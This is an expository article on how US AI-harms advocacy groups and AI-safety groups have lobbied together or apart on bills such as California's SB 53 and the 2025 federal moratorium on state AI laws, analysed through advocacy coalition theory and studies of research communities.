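# Policy coalitions between AI harms groups and AI safety groups

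## The two camps and the ways they lobby together

Policy coalitions between AI harms groups and AI safety groups are alliances between two kinds of advocacy organization that want governments to regulate AI for different reasons. Harms-focused groups work mainly on problems AI already causes people, such as discrimination in hiring and housing, surveillance, fraud and labor abuses. Safety-focused groups work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. In the United States, the two have lobbied together on some measures since 2023 and worked separately or opposed each other on others. The alliances have no common office or membership list. Each forms around a particular bill or letter, and the participants change from one to the next.

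Each camp has a research community behind it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers focus on injustice and on harms people have already suffered, while the safety papers focus mostly on what more capable systems could do. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance. A language model then scored how far each paper dealt with the other field, and 95.4% of the papers fell into a category the researchers call disengagement. The label implies little hostility, since a paper gets the lowest engagement score just by never addressing the other field, and only 32 papers counted as attempts to discredit it. Lobbyists who want something from the same committee can't ignore each other as easily as researchers can.

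### Who is in each camp

Seven organizations stand for the harms side here:

- The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) gave its own size as more than 240 national organizations when it wrote to a House Democratic commission on AI in July. Since September 2023 it has run a Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which covers AI and privacy, industry accountability and broadband access.
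- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sues and lobbies over biased automated decisions in employment, housing and credit, and in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* it asks for laws that mandate audits.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center has litigated and lobbied for privacy since 1994. EPIC's *About Us* lists an AI and Human Rights Project that seeks oversight of both commercial and government systems.
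- The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argues for civil rights and civil liberties before policymakers and courts in the US and Europe, and also works with companies on their product designs.
- The AI Now Institute does policy research on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. It takes no corporate money.
- DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, does research rooted in the communities that technology affects most.
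- Data & Society's *About Us* describes a research and policy institute that studies the social, political and economic effects of AI and automation.

On the safety side there are five:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, presents its work as national security policy. Its priorities include chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and malicious use of AI.
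- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from what it calls, in *Our mission*, "extreme large-scale risks". It makes grants as well as lobbying.
- Secure AI Project develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. It co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, and in Encode's press release on the bill its co-founder Thomas Woodside stressed transparency about the largest developers' safety practices.
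- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) dates from late 2023. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a tech entrepreneur.
- Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in 2020 while in high school, lobbies in Washington and the states on subjects from AI companions to nuclear weapons.

Groups within each camp have different priorities. Among the safety groups, the Action Fund wants to maintain American leadership in AI, while FLI believes companies are building frontier AI unsafely and without accountability. Among the harms groups, the Leadership Conference wants fair AI and the broadband people need to use it, while DAIR is prepared to block AI where it does more harm than good and rejects the idea that its spread is inevitable. A coalition therefore has to settle differences within each camp as well as between the two.

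### Where the sorting fails

ARI could go on either list. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, it says it works on current harms, national security concerns and emerging risks. Its donors include Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder) and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. Encode is nearly as hard to place. Its staff worked on both SB 53 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a 2026 interview with Revanur, described Encode's allies as "family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors, and AI safety researchers".

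Other organizations work mainly on issues besides AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, both signed *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, a June 2025 protest against a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Service Employees International Union signed it too. The union later appeared among the supporters of SB 53 in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, alongside several groups that fear AI could escape control.

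Of these groups, Economic Security Project has gone furthest on frontier models, through its California affiliate, though its main concern is economic. Economic Security California Action (2024) co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill to require safety precautions for the largest models, which the governor vetoed that year. Its parent organization exists to build "economic power for all Americans", and the affiliate argued to legislators that smaller firms compete at a disadvantage because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and barred price discrimination. An economic-justice group could support both provisions without any view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

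Child-safety groups don't divide neatly into the two camps. Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill on children and chatbots that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Three months later, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would back a single ballot measure in place of their two competing ones. In March, EPIC (2026), which works on similar subjects to Common Sense Media, joined child-safety advocates and technology policy groups in calling on OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because they thought it would limit families' ability to sue.

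The two camps are best read as describing where a group puts most of its effort. A group's camp predicts its first concerns fairly well but its allies much less well.

### How a bill becomes law

Much of the lobbying happens in California and in Congress, and the two differ in ways that shape what a coalition can do.

In California, a state senator or assembly member introduces a bill. Policy committees in that chamber examine its content, and an appropriations committee examines its cost. If the full chamber passes it, the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes (concurrence) before the bill goes to the governor to sign or veto. For example, one Senate committee passed SB 53 by 13 to 0 before the Judiciary Committee took it up, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The bill passed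 the Assembly on September 13, 2025, and the governor had until October 12 to sign or veto it.

Bills often die without a vote against them. An appropriations committee can put an expensive bill on its "suspense file" and leave it there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists earlier AI bills and what had happened to them. A proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence was on the suspense file. A bill on research into government uses of AI had never had a hearing. Lawmakers had replaced the text of a 2021 bill on automated decision systems in state purchasing with text on a different subject. Advocacy groups therefore have to work mostly in committee, where a few members and their staff decide what happens to a bill.

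A federal bill also goes through committees. The House and Senate must pass identical text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Few AI bills can get that many, so people on every side try to attach their provisions to large bills that Congress is likely to pass anyway. Advocates then work to get a few paragraphs into or out of a very long bill on other matters. Encode's staff helped get limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems into the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* recounts how Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to budget legislation. Budget bills of that kind need only a simple majority.

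Cruz's proposal, the 2025 moratorium, was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a national minimum and let states go further, or it can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. The moratorium was unusual because it would have halted state enforcement without adding federal safeguards. The same sentence covered laws on AI models and on automated decision systems, so both a civil rights group with a stake in Colorado's AI law and a safety group with a stake in rules for frontier models had something to lose.

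States can also preempt city and county rules. Late amendments to California's SB 53 included preemption of local rules on frontier models, according to a summary by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Groups that sponsored the bill thus accepted state preemption of local rules while many advocates were resisting federal preemption of state laws, so opposition to preemption is not a fixed principle.

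### Forms of joint action, from cheapest to costliest

Signing a joint letter takes the least commitment. One or more conveners draft a text, circulate it and collect names. A signer has to read it, clear it internally and be willing to be listed with the other signers, but has no further obligations. In the Leadership Conference's letter to the Senate, the signers even noted that some of them were still debating the state bills whose future they were defending. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for research communities that share a venue while leaving their disagreements alone, and they point out that this can present a united front to regulators. A sign-on letter works in much the same way.

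Taking a formal position on a bill requires more of a group, because the text keeps changing. California committees name supporters and opponents in their analyses, so a group that has declared support must keep reading amendments and decide whether it still supports the bill. A group can also take a conditional position. "Support if amended" means it will support the bill only if lawmakers make named changes, and "oppose unless amended" means it will oppose the bill until they do. The printed lists omit much of this detail. In April 2024 FLI was listed simply as a supporter of SB 1047, although it had asked the bill's author to limit private donations to CalCompute, fearing that big technology companies would use them to gain influence. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, was listed simply as an opponent, although it had praised CalCompute.

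Legislators can ask a group's witness anything, including about parts of the bill the group would rather not discuss, and the answers go on the record. Testifying therefore takes preparation and some expertise. CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, has testified at a Senate hearing on AI and human rights, and AI Now's Aashna Agarwal testified before a New York City Council committee in October 2026. When two organizations testify for the same bill, each also has to know roughly what the other will say.

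Sponsoring a bill together is a greater commitment because the groups have to keep working together throughout the campaign. In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it, but in California the term also covers outside organizations that help write the bill and campaign for it. These co-sponsors look for supporters, answer objections and help negotiate amendments. They also become associated with the compromises. The amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final changes. When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action called it the end of a "multi-year campaign" by the bill's author and the three co-sponsors.

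Sharing money or staff is the closest form of cooperation and the hardest to observe. Tax law also restricts how groups can share money. EPIC and AI Now are 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. The Action Fund and ARI are 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby without that limit, do some electoral work and keep their donors' names private. They can also give money to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on campaign advertising. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, for doing this. A charity and a 501(c)(4) can therefore support the same bill but be unable to pay for the same campaign. A shared donor is also weaker evidence of an alliance than it seems. ARI, for example, receives money from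 two very different philanthropies and says it operates independently of both.

Staff moves at Encode connect safety groups and the legislators they work with, but do little to connect safety groups with AI harms groups. Two of Encode's lawyers, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its California policy director, Seve Christian, had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Of the people on Encode's staff page, Jesse Rothman comes closest to having moved between the two camps. He manages Encode's coalitions and previously ran an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice.

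### What a missing name means

A group's absence from a public letter or committee list does not mean it opposed the cause. The ACLU, CDT and EPIC signed the Leadership Conference's 2025 letter against the moratorium. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society did not, and neither did any of the five safety groups. Yet Encode, one of those safety groups, worked against the moratorium through other channels and lists its defeat among its own achievements.

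A group may also be absent for mundane reasons. The convener may not have asked it, it may have disliked one paragraph, or nobody may have had time to clear the text before the deadline. Research institutes may also take fewer positions on bills than membership organizations do. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 records no "timely" opposition, but some opponents may have written late or not yet made up their minds. None of the seven harms-focused groups appears as a supporter or an opponent in the April 2024 analysis of SB 1047. By itself, that shows only that the committee listed no position from them at that stage.

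When a group actually opposes a measure, there is usually evidence. The group files or testifies against it, or writes to demand its withdrawal, as EPIC and its allies did with OpenAI's ballot measure.

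## Why the two camps distrust each other

The two camps disagree about facts, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They also suspect each other's motives, and three public statements from spring 2023 did much to make those suspicions public.

### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The first work cited in its notes was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

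On March 31, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused FLI of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also called longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, a dangerous ideology. The charge of ignoring harms was a little unfair, since FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, though mostly as future problems. Both groups wanted laws to make developers more accountable, but they disagreed about which dangers justified such laws and who should have a say.

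On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the press release, the center called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, but the statement doesn't mention them. It also contains no policy proposal, so an executive could sign it without accepting any particular rule.

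### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics on the harms side object to talk of an AI doomsday while AI is already doing damage. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop such talk, and Gebru made a similar case at RightsCon, a human rights conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already answered this objection in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to FLI's support for measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act.

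Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
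- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues mainly dispute the first. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains the increase better than warnings of extinction do. Extra money could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Uuk works at FLI, so the paper is partly a defense by an interested party. And pointing out that nobody has shown a causal link is weaker than showing there isn't one.

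Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for a distraction effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

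The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. One result did fit the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

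Ordinary readers seem able to worry about both present harms and catastrophic risks. Committees, regulators and foundations might still behave differently, because they have to choose what to discuss and fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that institutional question as open, and two events from late 2023 point in different directions. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth included democracy and civil rights. The organizers said other international and national processes could better handle present harms, which is unlikely to have reassured people who feared those harms were being sidelined.

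Safety groups also have a selfish reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They say messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and argue that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a safety group that wants voters' support will end up discussing many of the same problems as a harms group.

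### Companies and donors

A harsher accusation is that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies building AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists each side's grievances against the other, including several versions of this one. An executive who warns that AI might end the world is also advertising how powerful it is, which helps with publicity, hiring and investment. Lawmakers may then turn to the same executives for advice, and the executives can propose rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or rules that cover hypothetical future systems but not today's products. The three chief executives' signatures on the extinction statement made the accusation easier to believe.

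The versions don't fit together very well, because a company that wants to regulate itself has a different aim from one that wants strict rules to keep out competitors. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many signers of the extinction statement, including academics and politicians, did not share the executives' interests. It would also be odd for a company to want the pause letter, in which FLI asked for liability and audits and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval.

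Companies may still gain from the warnings. Some people on the harms side would accept a fairly modest concession. Bristow and colleagues report that they want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. For a particular bill, looking at what the companies lobby for is a more direct check on capture.

Harms-side critics also distrust the safety camp's donors. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk's foundation was a major FLI donor and gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.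 Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Bristow and colleagues also cite Politico's October 2023 report on a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington, which covered AI policy work funded by Coefficient Giving. Harms-side critics believe such money has helped the safety camp recruit students and place sympathetic people in influential jobs.

Some safety researchers dispute that their side has more resources. They also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, and the same argument could apply whoever pays those advocates. Harms groups also rely on a few large donors. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million each from the Ford and MacArthur foundations in 2021 and another $1.1 million from Ford in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These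 sums date from 2021 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to the funding of later campaigns. They do suggest that the complaint specific to safety money is how close some of it is to the AI industry, since both camps depend on a few donors.

### What the safety side holds against harms-first policy

Many safety researchers think the harms side dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. They point out that capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody knows how to ensure that a very powerful system's goals are compatible with people's. If they are right, a policy that deals only with biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, a comparison that Bristow and colleagues record.

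Harms-side researchers answer that the probability of an AI escaping control is negligible for the foreseeable future, and that people who estimate it have no evidence for their numbers. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss the safety camp's expectations as hype. But a capable system is not necessarily uncontrollable, so the improvement doesn't settle the argument.

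Dismissive language has deepened the distrust. Critics have called language models "spicy autocorrect" and compared concern about extinction to a religion. Some have traced the whole safety agenda to eugenics, using the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideas that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Safety researchers object that this lumps together distinct ideas. Meanwhile, people who spent years documenting algorithmic harms have heard their work dismissed as "pet issues", and some suffered professionally for raising those harms.

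Another objection is that engineers can't build a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a model unless someone makes it more specific. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It has some force against ethics papers but much less against harms-side lobbying. Gebru and colleagues asked for a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, which is at least as specific as FLI's request. Mitchell told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and FLI had to suggest a possible threshold, based on training computation, in its FAQs.

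Bristow and colleagues find two disagreements beneath these complaints. The first is about how likely AI is to escape control, and evidence could in principle shift it. The second is about values. Safety advocates are broadly utilitarian and try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Harms advocates give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens, and political scientists would expect a belief of that kind to change slowly, if at all.

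### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only one list as safety or ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed. They classed authors the same way and linked those who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

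In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of those chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (Their abstract gives the 5% figure as a share of papers, but the results are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people.

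The comparison figures make that conclusion less dramatic. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. When they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of connections, the share was 77.0%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, a pattern found in many research networks. The number of pairs the chains can reach is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, they connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But 51% of the people who published repeatedly counted as mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields.

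Co-authorship is limited evidence about lobbying. Writing a paper together usually takes months and a shared research question, but signing a joint letter doesn't. Few lobbyists or organizers publish at these conferences, and two groups can campaign for the same bill even if their staff have never written a paper together. Co-authorship data also can't show whether the camps are hostile to each other or just study different subjects. At most, it suggests that a legislator's office looking for a researcher whom both camps know personally has fairly few to choose from.

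Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they engage with the other field. Few engaged with it at all, and those that did differed by field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers mentioned ethics more often, but rarely beyond a passing reference. These patterns roughly match the complaints of safety researchers that the ethics camp scorns their work, and of ethics researchers that the safety camp pays only lip service to theirs.

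Both fields study opaque models, weak governance, unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use, but researchers often want different things from the same topic. In ethics papers, governance is mainly a way to decide who is liable, while in safety papers it is more a way to keep systems reliable. When anyone can download a model, safety researchers think first of misuse, while ethics researchers think first of accountability and who controls AI. Lobbyists from the two camps could therefore agree that a bill should cover a subject but ask for different clauses.

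Ethics researchers have done substantial work on audits. Yet among the papers that tried to connect the two fields, only 1 of 21 from the ethics side addressed public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reports, compared with 13 of 38 from the safety side.

### Doubts about the two-camp picture

Bristow and colleagues call the division a "false binary". People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous, whether corporate power threatens democracy and how far anyone can steer technology. Their answers come in combinations that neither stereotype describes, and each camp includes people on different sides of the usual political divisions. The labels also do damage. Calling discrimination a "near-term" concern hints that people who work on it are shortsighted, and reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing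 software doesn't threaten anyone's safety. Bristow and colleagues warn that once people sort themselves into two sides, there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with an opponent carries weight because it is unexpected.

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) also sees the borders between the camps as fluid, but thinks the 2023 dispute had a real intellectual cause. In her account, safety researchers tend to judge a model by what it does on a test, while ethics researchers ask how a society produced and uses it. People with such different ideas of evidence can misunderstand each other even when discussing the same system.

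Some work doesn't fit either camp. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. On that view, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to fight present harms. FLI cited the paper in its pause letter, which also suggests that the organizations read more of the same work than their public quarrel implied. The co-authorship figures still show clusters, so the stereotypes have some basis, but they are a poor guide to what any one person believes.

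Not everyone wants the gap closed. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject the idea that there is value on "both sides", but believe these critics are a minority. They withheld several references to protect the people involved, and did not name their reviewers because the topic was so sensitive.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities (building ties between people and institutions), bridging worldviews (reconciling moral and political values), and bridging problems (working on a difficulty both fields recognize). They argue only for bridging problems. The other two may be impossible because the fields have different priorities and funders, and may also be unwise because a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research. Open confrontation can also be useful, for example by exposing whose evidence counts as authoritative. Under polite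 coexistence, one camp may borrow the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own work, a risk that either camp might recognize from a joint letter.

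## What advocacy coalition theory predicts

According to the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, groups become allies because they hold similar beliefs about a policy problem. Harms-focused and safety-focused groups hold rather different beliefs, so on a simple reading they should rarely be allies for long. Research on new policy fields suggests there is more room for cooperation, and some explanations of alliances hardly depend on shared beliefs.

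### How the framework works

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) begins with the policy subsystem, which is a policy subject in a particular territory and everyone who tries to influence it, including officials, scientists, journalists and lobbyists. Subsystems overlap. For example, a California bill on frontier models belongs to a state subsystem inside a national one, and it may also touch on employment or consumer law, which other people have debated for decades.

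Nobody has time to study every proposal from scratch. People interpret new information through what they already believe, and the framework sorts those beliefs into three tiers:

- Deep core beliefs are general values that apply in any field, such as how far governments should interfere in markets.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy field. They concern whose welfare counts most, how serious the problem is, what causes it and what to do about it.
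- Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the size of a fine or which agency should receive a report.

Deep core beliefs hardly ever change, policy core beliefs change slowly, and secondary beliefs are fairly easy to give up. Two groups with the same policy core beliefs can therefore bargain over a secondary matter such as a fine, but groups whose policy core beliefs differ may disagree about what the law is for.

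Sabatier called policy core beliefs the glue of a coalition. Deep core beliefs are too general to hold one together, since two organizations can both believe in strong government and never have a reason to meet. Secondary beliefs are too narrow to keep people together for years. Allies who agree on the policy core also cooperate more easily because they spend less time negotiating with each other.

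Fear of opponents also helps coalitions form. People remember defeats better than victories, so they tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. This is called the devil shift, and it pushes allies together by making inaction look dangerous. It can divide AI harms and AI safety groups, which exaggerated each other's bad faith in 2023, or unite them if both direct their suspicion at AI companies.

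Members of an advocacy coalition must coordinate as well as share similar beliefs. Coordination is weak when groups exchange information or adjust their own plans to suit a shared goal, and strong when they write a plan together and carry it out. Signing a joint letter is near the weak end, while co-sponsoring a California bill is strong coordination.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe four routes to policy change:

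- Something happens outside the field, such as an election.
- Something happens inside it, such as an accident with an AI system. People find it easier to assign blame for an event of this kind.
- Members of a coalition learn something that changes their beliefs.
- Opposing coalitions negotiate an agreement, usually because neither can bear the status quo and neither has anywhere else to take its demands.

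None of these is enough by itself, since some coalition has to exploit the opportunity. The condition that a group has no other venue is hard to meet in the United States, where a group that loses in Congress can try states such as California or New York. Federal preemption would remove some of those alternatives. It would also fit one of the framework's oldest hypotheses, that a government seldom changes the core of a policy while the coalition behind it remains in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change.

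Advocacy coalition theory also predicts that opponents are most likely to learn from each other when their conflict is moderate, they meet in a prestigious forum with professional norms, and they accept the same data. A dispute about how quickly companies should report incidents is therefore more promising than one about the probability that AI will escape human control, which fits these conditions poorly.

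In a chapter also called *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding argues that the framework mostly describes how people form beliefs and feed them into policy, and that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial and have little empirical support. That is a good reason to use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong, and not just as a vocabulary.

### New policy fields

Researchers who use the framework prefer to follow a field for at least ten years. Both AI camps have done organized lobbying for much less time, and theories about mature fields may not apply to them.

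*Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) defines a new, or nascent, field by three features: the issue or the way people understand it is new, governments have little or no policy on it, and nobody is sure which level of government should deal with it. AI policy in the United States now has only some of these features. Several states have passed laws, but the argument over state and federal authority continues.

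Ingold and colleagues surveyed organizations involved in three Swiss debates, on food waste, antibiotic resistance and fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel. They asked each organization which goals it put first (policy core beliefs), which measures it supported (secondary beliefs) and which others it coordinated with strongly. They then divided the organizations into two groups by goals, and separately into two groups by measures.

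Organizations' priorities didn't match their policy positions well. In the fracking debate, six of the 22 organizations differed from the rest by giving priority to the environment, safety and social equity. But 18 supported restrictions on fracking or a ban, so 12 organizations with different priorities were on the same side as the six. Cooperation didn't follow beliefs closely either. In the antibiotics debate, five farming, meat, pharmacy and veterinary organizations opposed market-based rules. They reported coordinating with organizations on the other, larger side in 24% of possible cases, compared with 16% among the organizations on that side.

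The surveys are small, and dividing organizations into exactly two groups may create a sharper boundary than the organizations would recognize. Switzerland is also a consensus democracy. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (2025) argues that coordination works differently in majoritarian systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to Congress. Still, the Swiss cases show that groups can want the same rule for different reasons and work with people whose beliefs they don't share.

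In *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Garic and Leifeld (2025) describe how coalitions form as a policy field matures. In their model, most organizations start by searching for solutions together, even across party lines, while a few protect their own industries. The searchers then divide over which solution is best. Finally, the smaller groups merge with compatible ones until two opposing coalitions remain. Garic and Leifeld studied British newspaper coverage of COVID-19, recording 523 statements by 113 organizations in March 2020 and 1,631 by 248 that autumn.

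Harms-focused and safety-focused groups could therefore end up in one coalition if the main dispute becomes whether to regulate AI companies at all, or on opposite sides if it becomes which rules to trade away for others. The British debate is an imperfect comparison because a pandemic forced governments to decide within weeks, and because Garic and Leifeld measured what organizations said in newspapers, not whether they worked together.

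### Sorting the beliefs of two organizations

The ACLU and FLI, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, are a useful test of the three tiers. The table sorts what each has said it wants by tier. The deep core row is partly inferred from their work, since advocacy groups seldom publish a clear list of their most general values.

| Belief | ACLU | FLI | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Individual rights limit what governments and companies may do | People should steer powerful technology away from large-scale disaster | Different but compatible |
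| Policy core: whose welfare comes first | People whom automated systems treat unfairly when they seek jobs, homes or credit | Everyone whom a catastrophe would harm | Apart |
| Policy core: the most serious problem | Discrimination that already happens | Extreme harm from more capable systems | Apart |
| Policy core: the cause | Organizations use biased systems and don't have to answer for them | Companies build frontier models unsafely and without accountability | Partly together |
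| Policy core: what to do | Bind companies by law | Bind companies by law, and pause the largest training runs | Together on law, apart on a pause |
| Secondary | Mandatory audits | Outside audits, liability, watermarks and tracking of computing power | Together on audits |

Whether AI harms groups and AI safety groups belong to the same advocacy coalition depends on which policy core belief counts most. They are natural allies if it is the belief that governments must regulate AI companies, but not if it is the belief about whose welfare comes first. The framework doesn't specify which one does, and its creators have admitted that researchers measure the tiers of belief inconsistently. Garic and Leifeld didn't try to separate policy core from secondary beliefs, because they thought the two overlapped too much.

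*Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* analyzes 1,410 statements by 332 organizations in three national newspapers in 2007 and 2008. It links two organizations whenever both took the same side on a belief, then uses an algorithm to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. The organizations formed three coalitions, divided by general beliefs about whether climate science was valid, whether the environment should come before the economy, and whether government should regulate industry. Opinions on specific measures did not divide the coalitions. Cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits, had supporters in more than one coalition.

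If AI policy follows that pattern, the ACLU and FLI could support audits together and still belong to different coalitions. But the researchers deliberately chose to study two years of unusual agreement. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House but failed in the Senate, and opinions became more polarized afterward.

Even on audits, the ACLU and FLI may agree less than they appear to. The ACLU would presumably want an auditor to check whether a hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of their race, while FLI would want to know whether a frontier model could do something catastrophic. Few auditors would be good at both kinds of audit.

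### Coalitions in studies of AI policy

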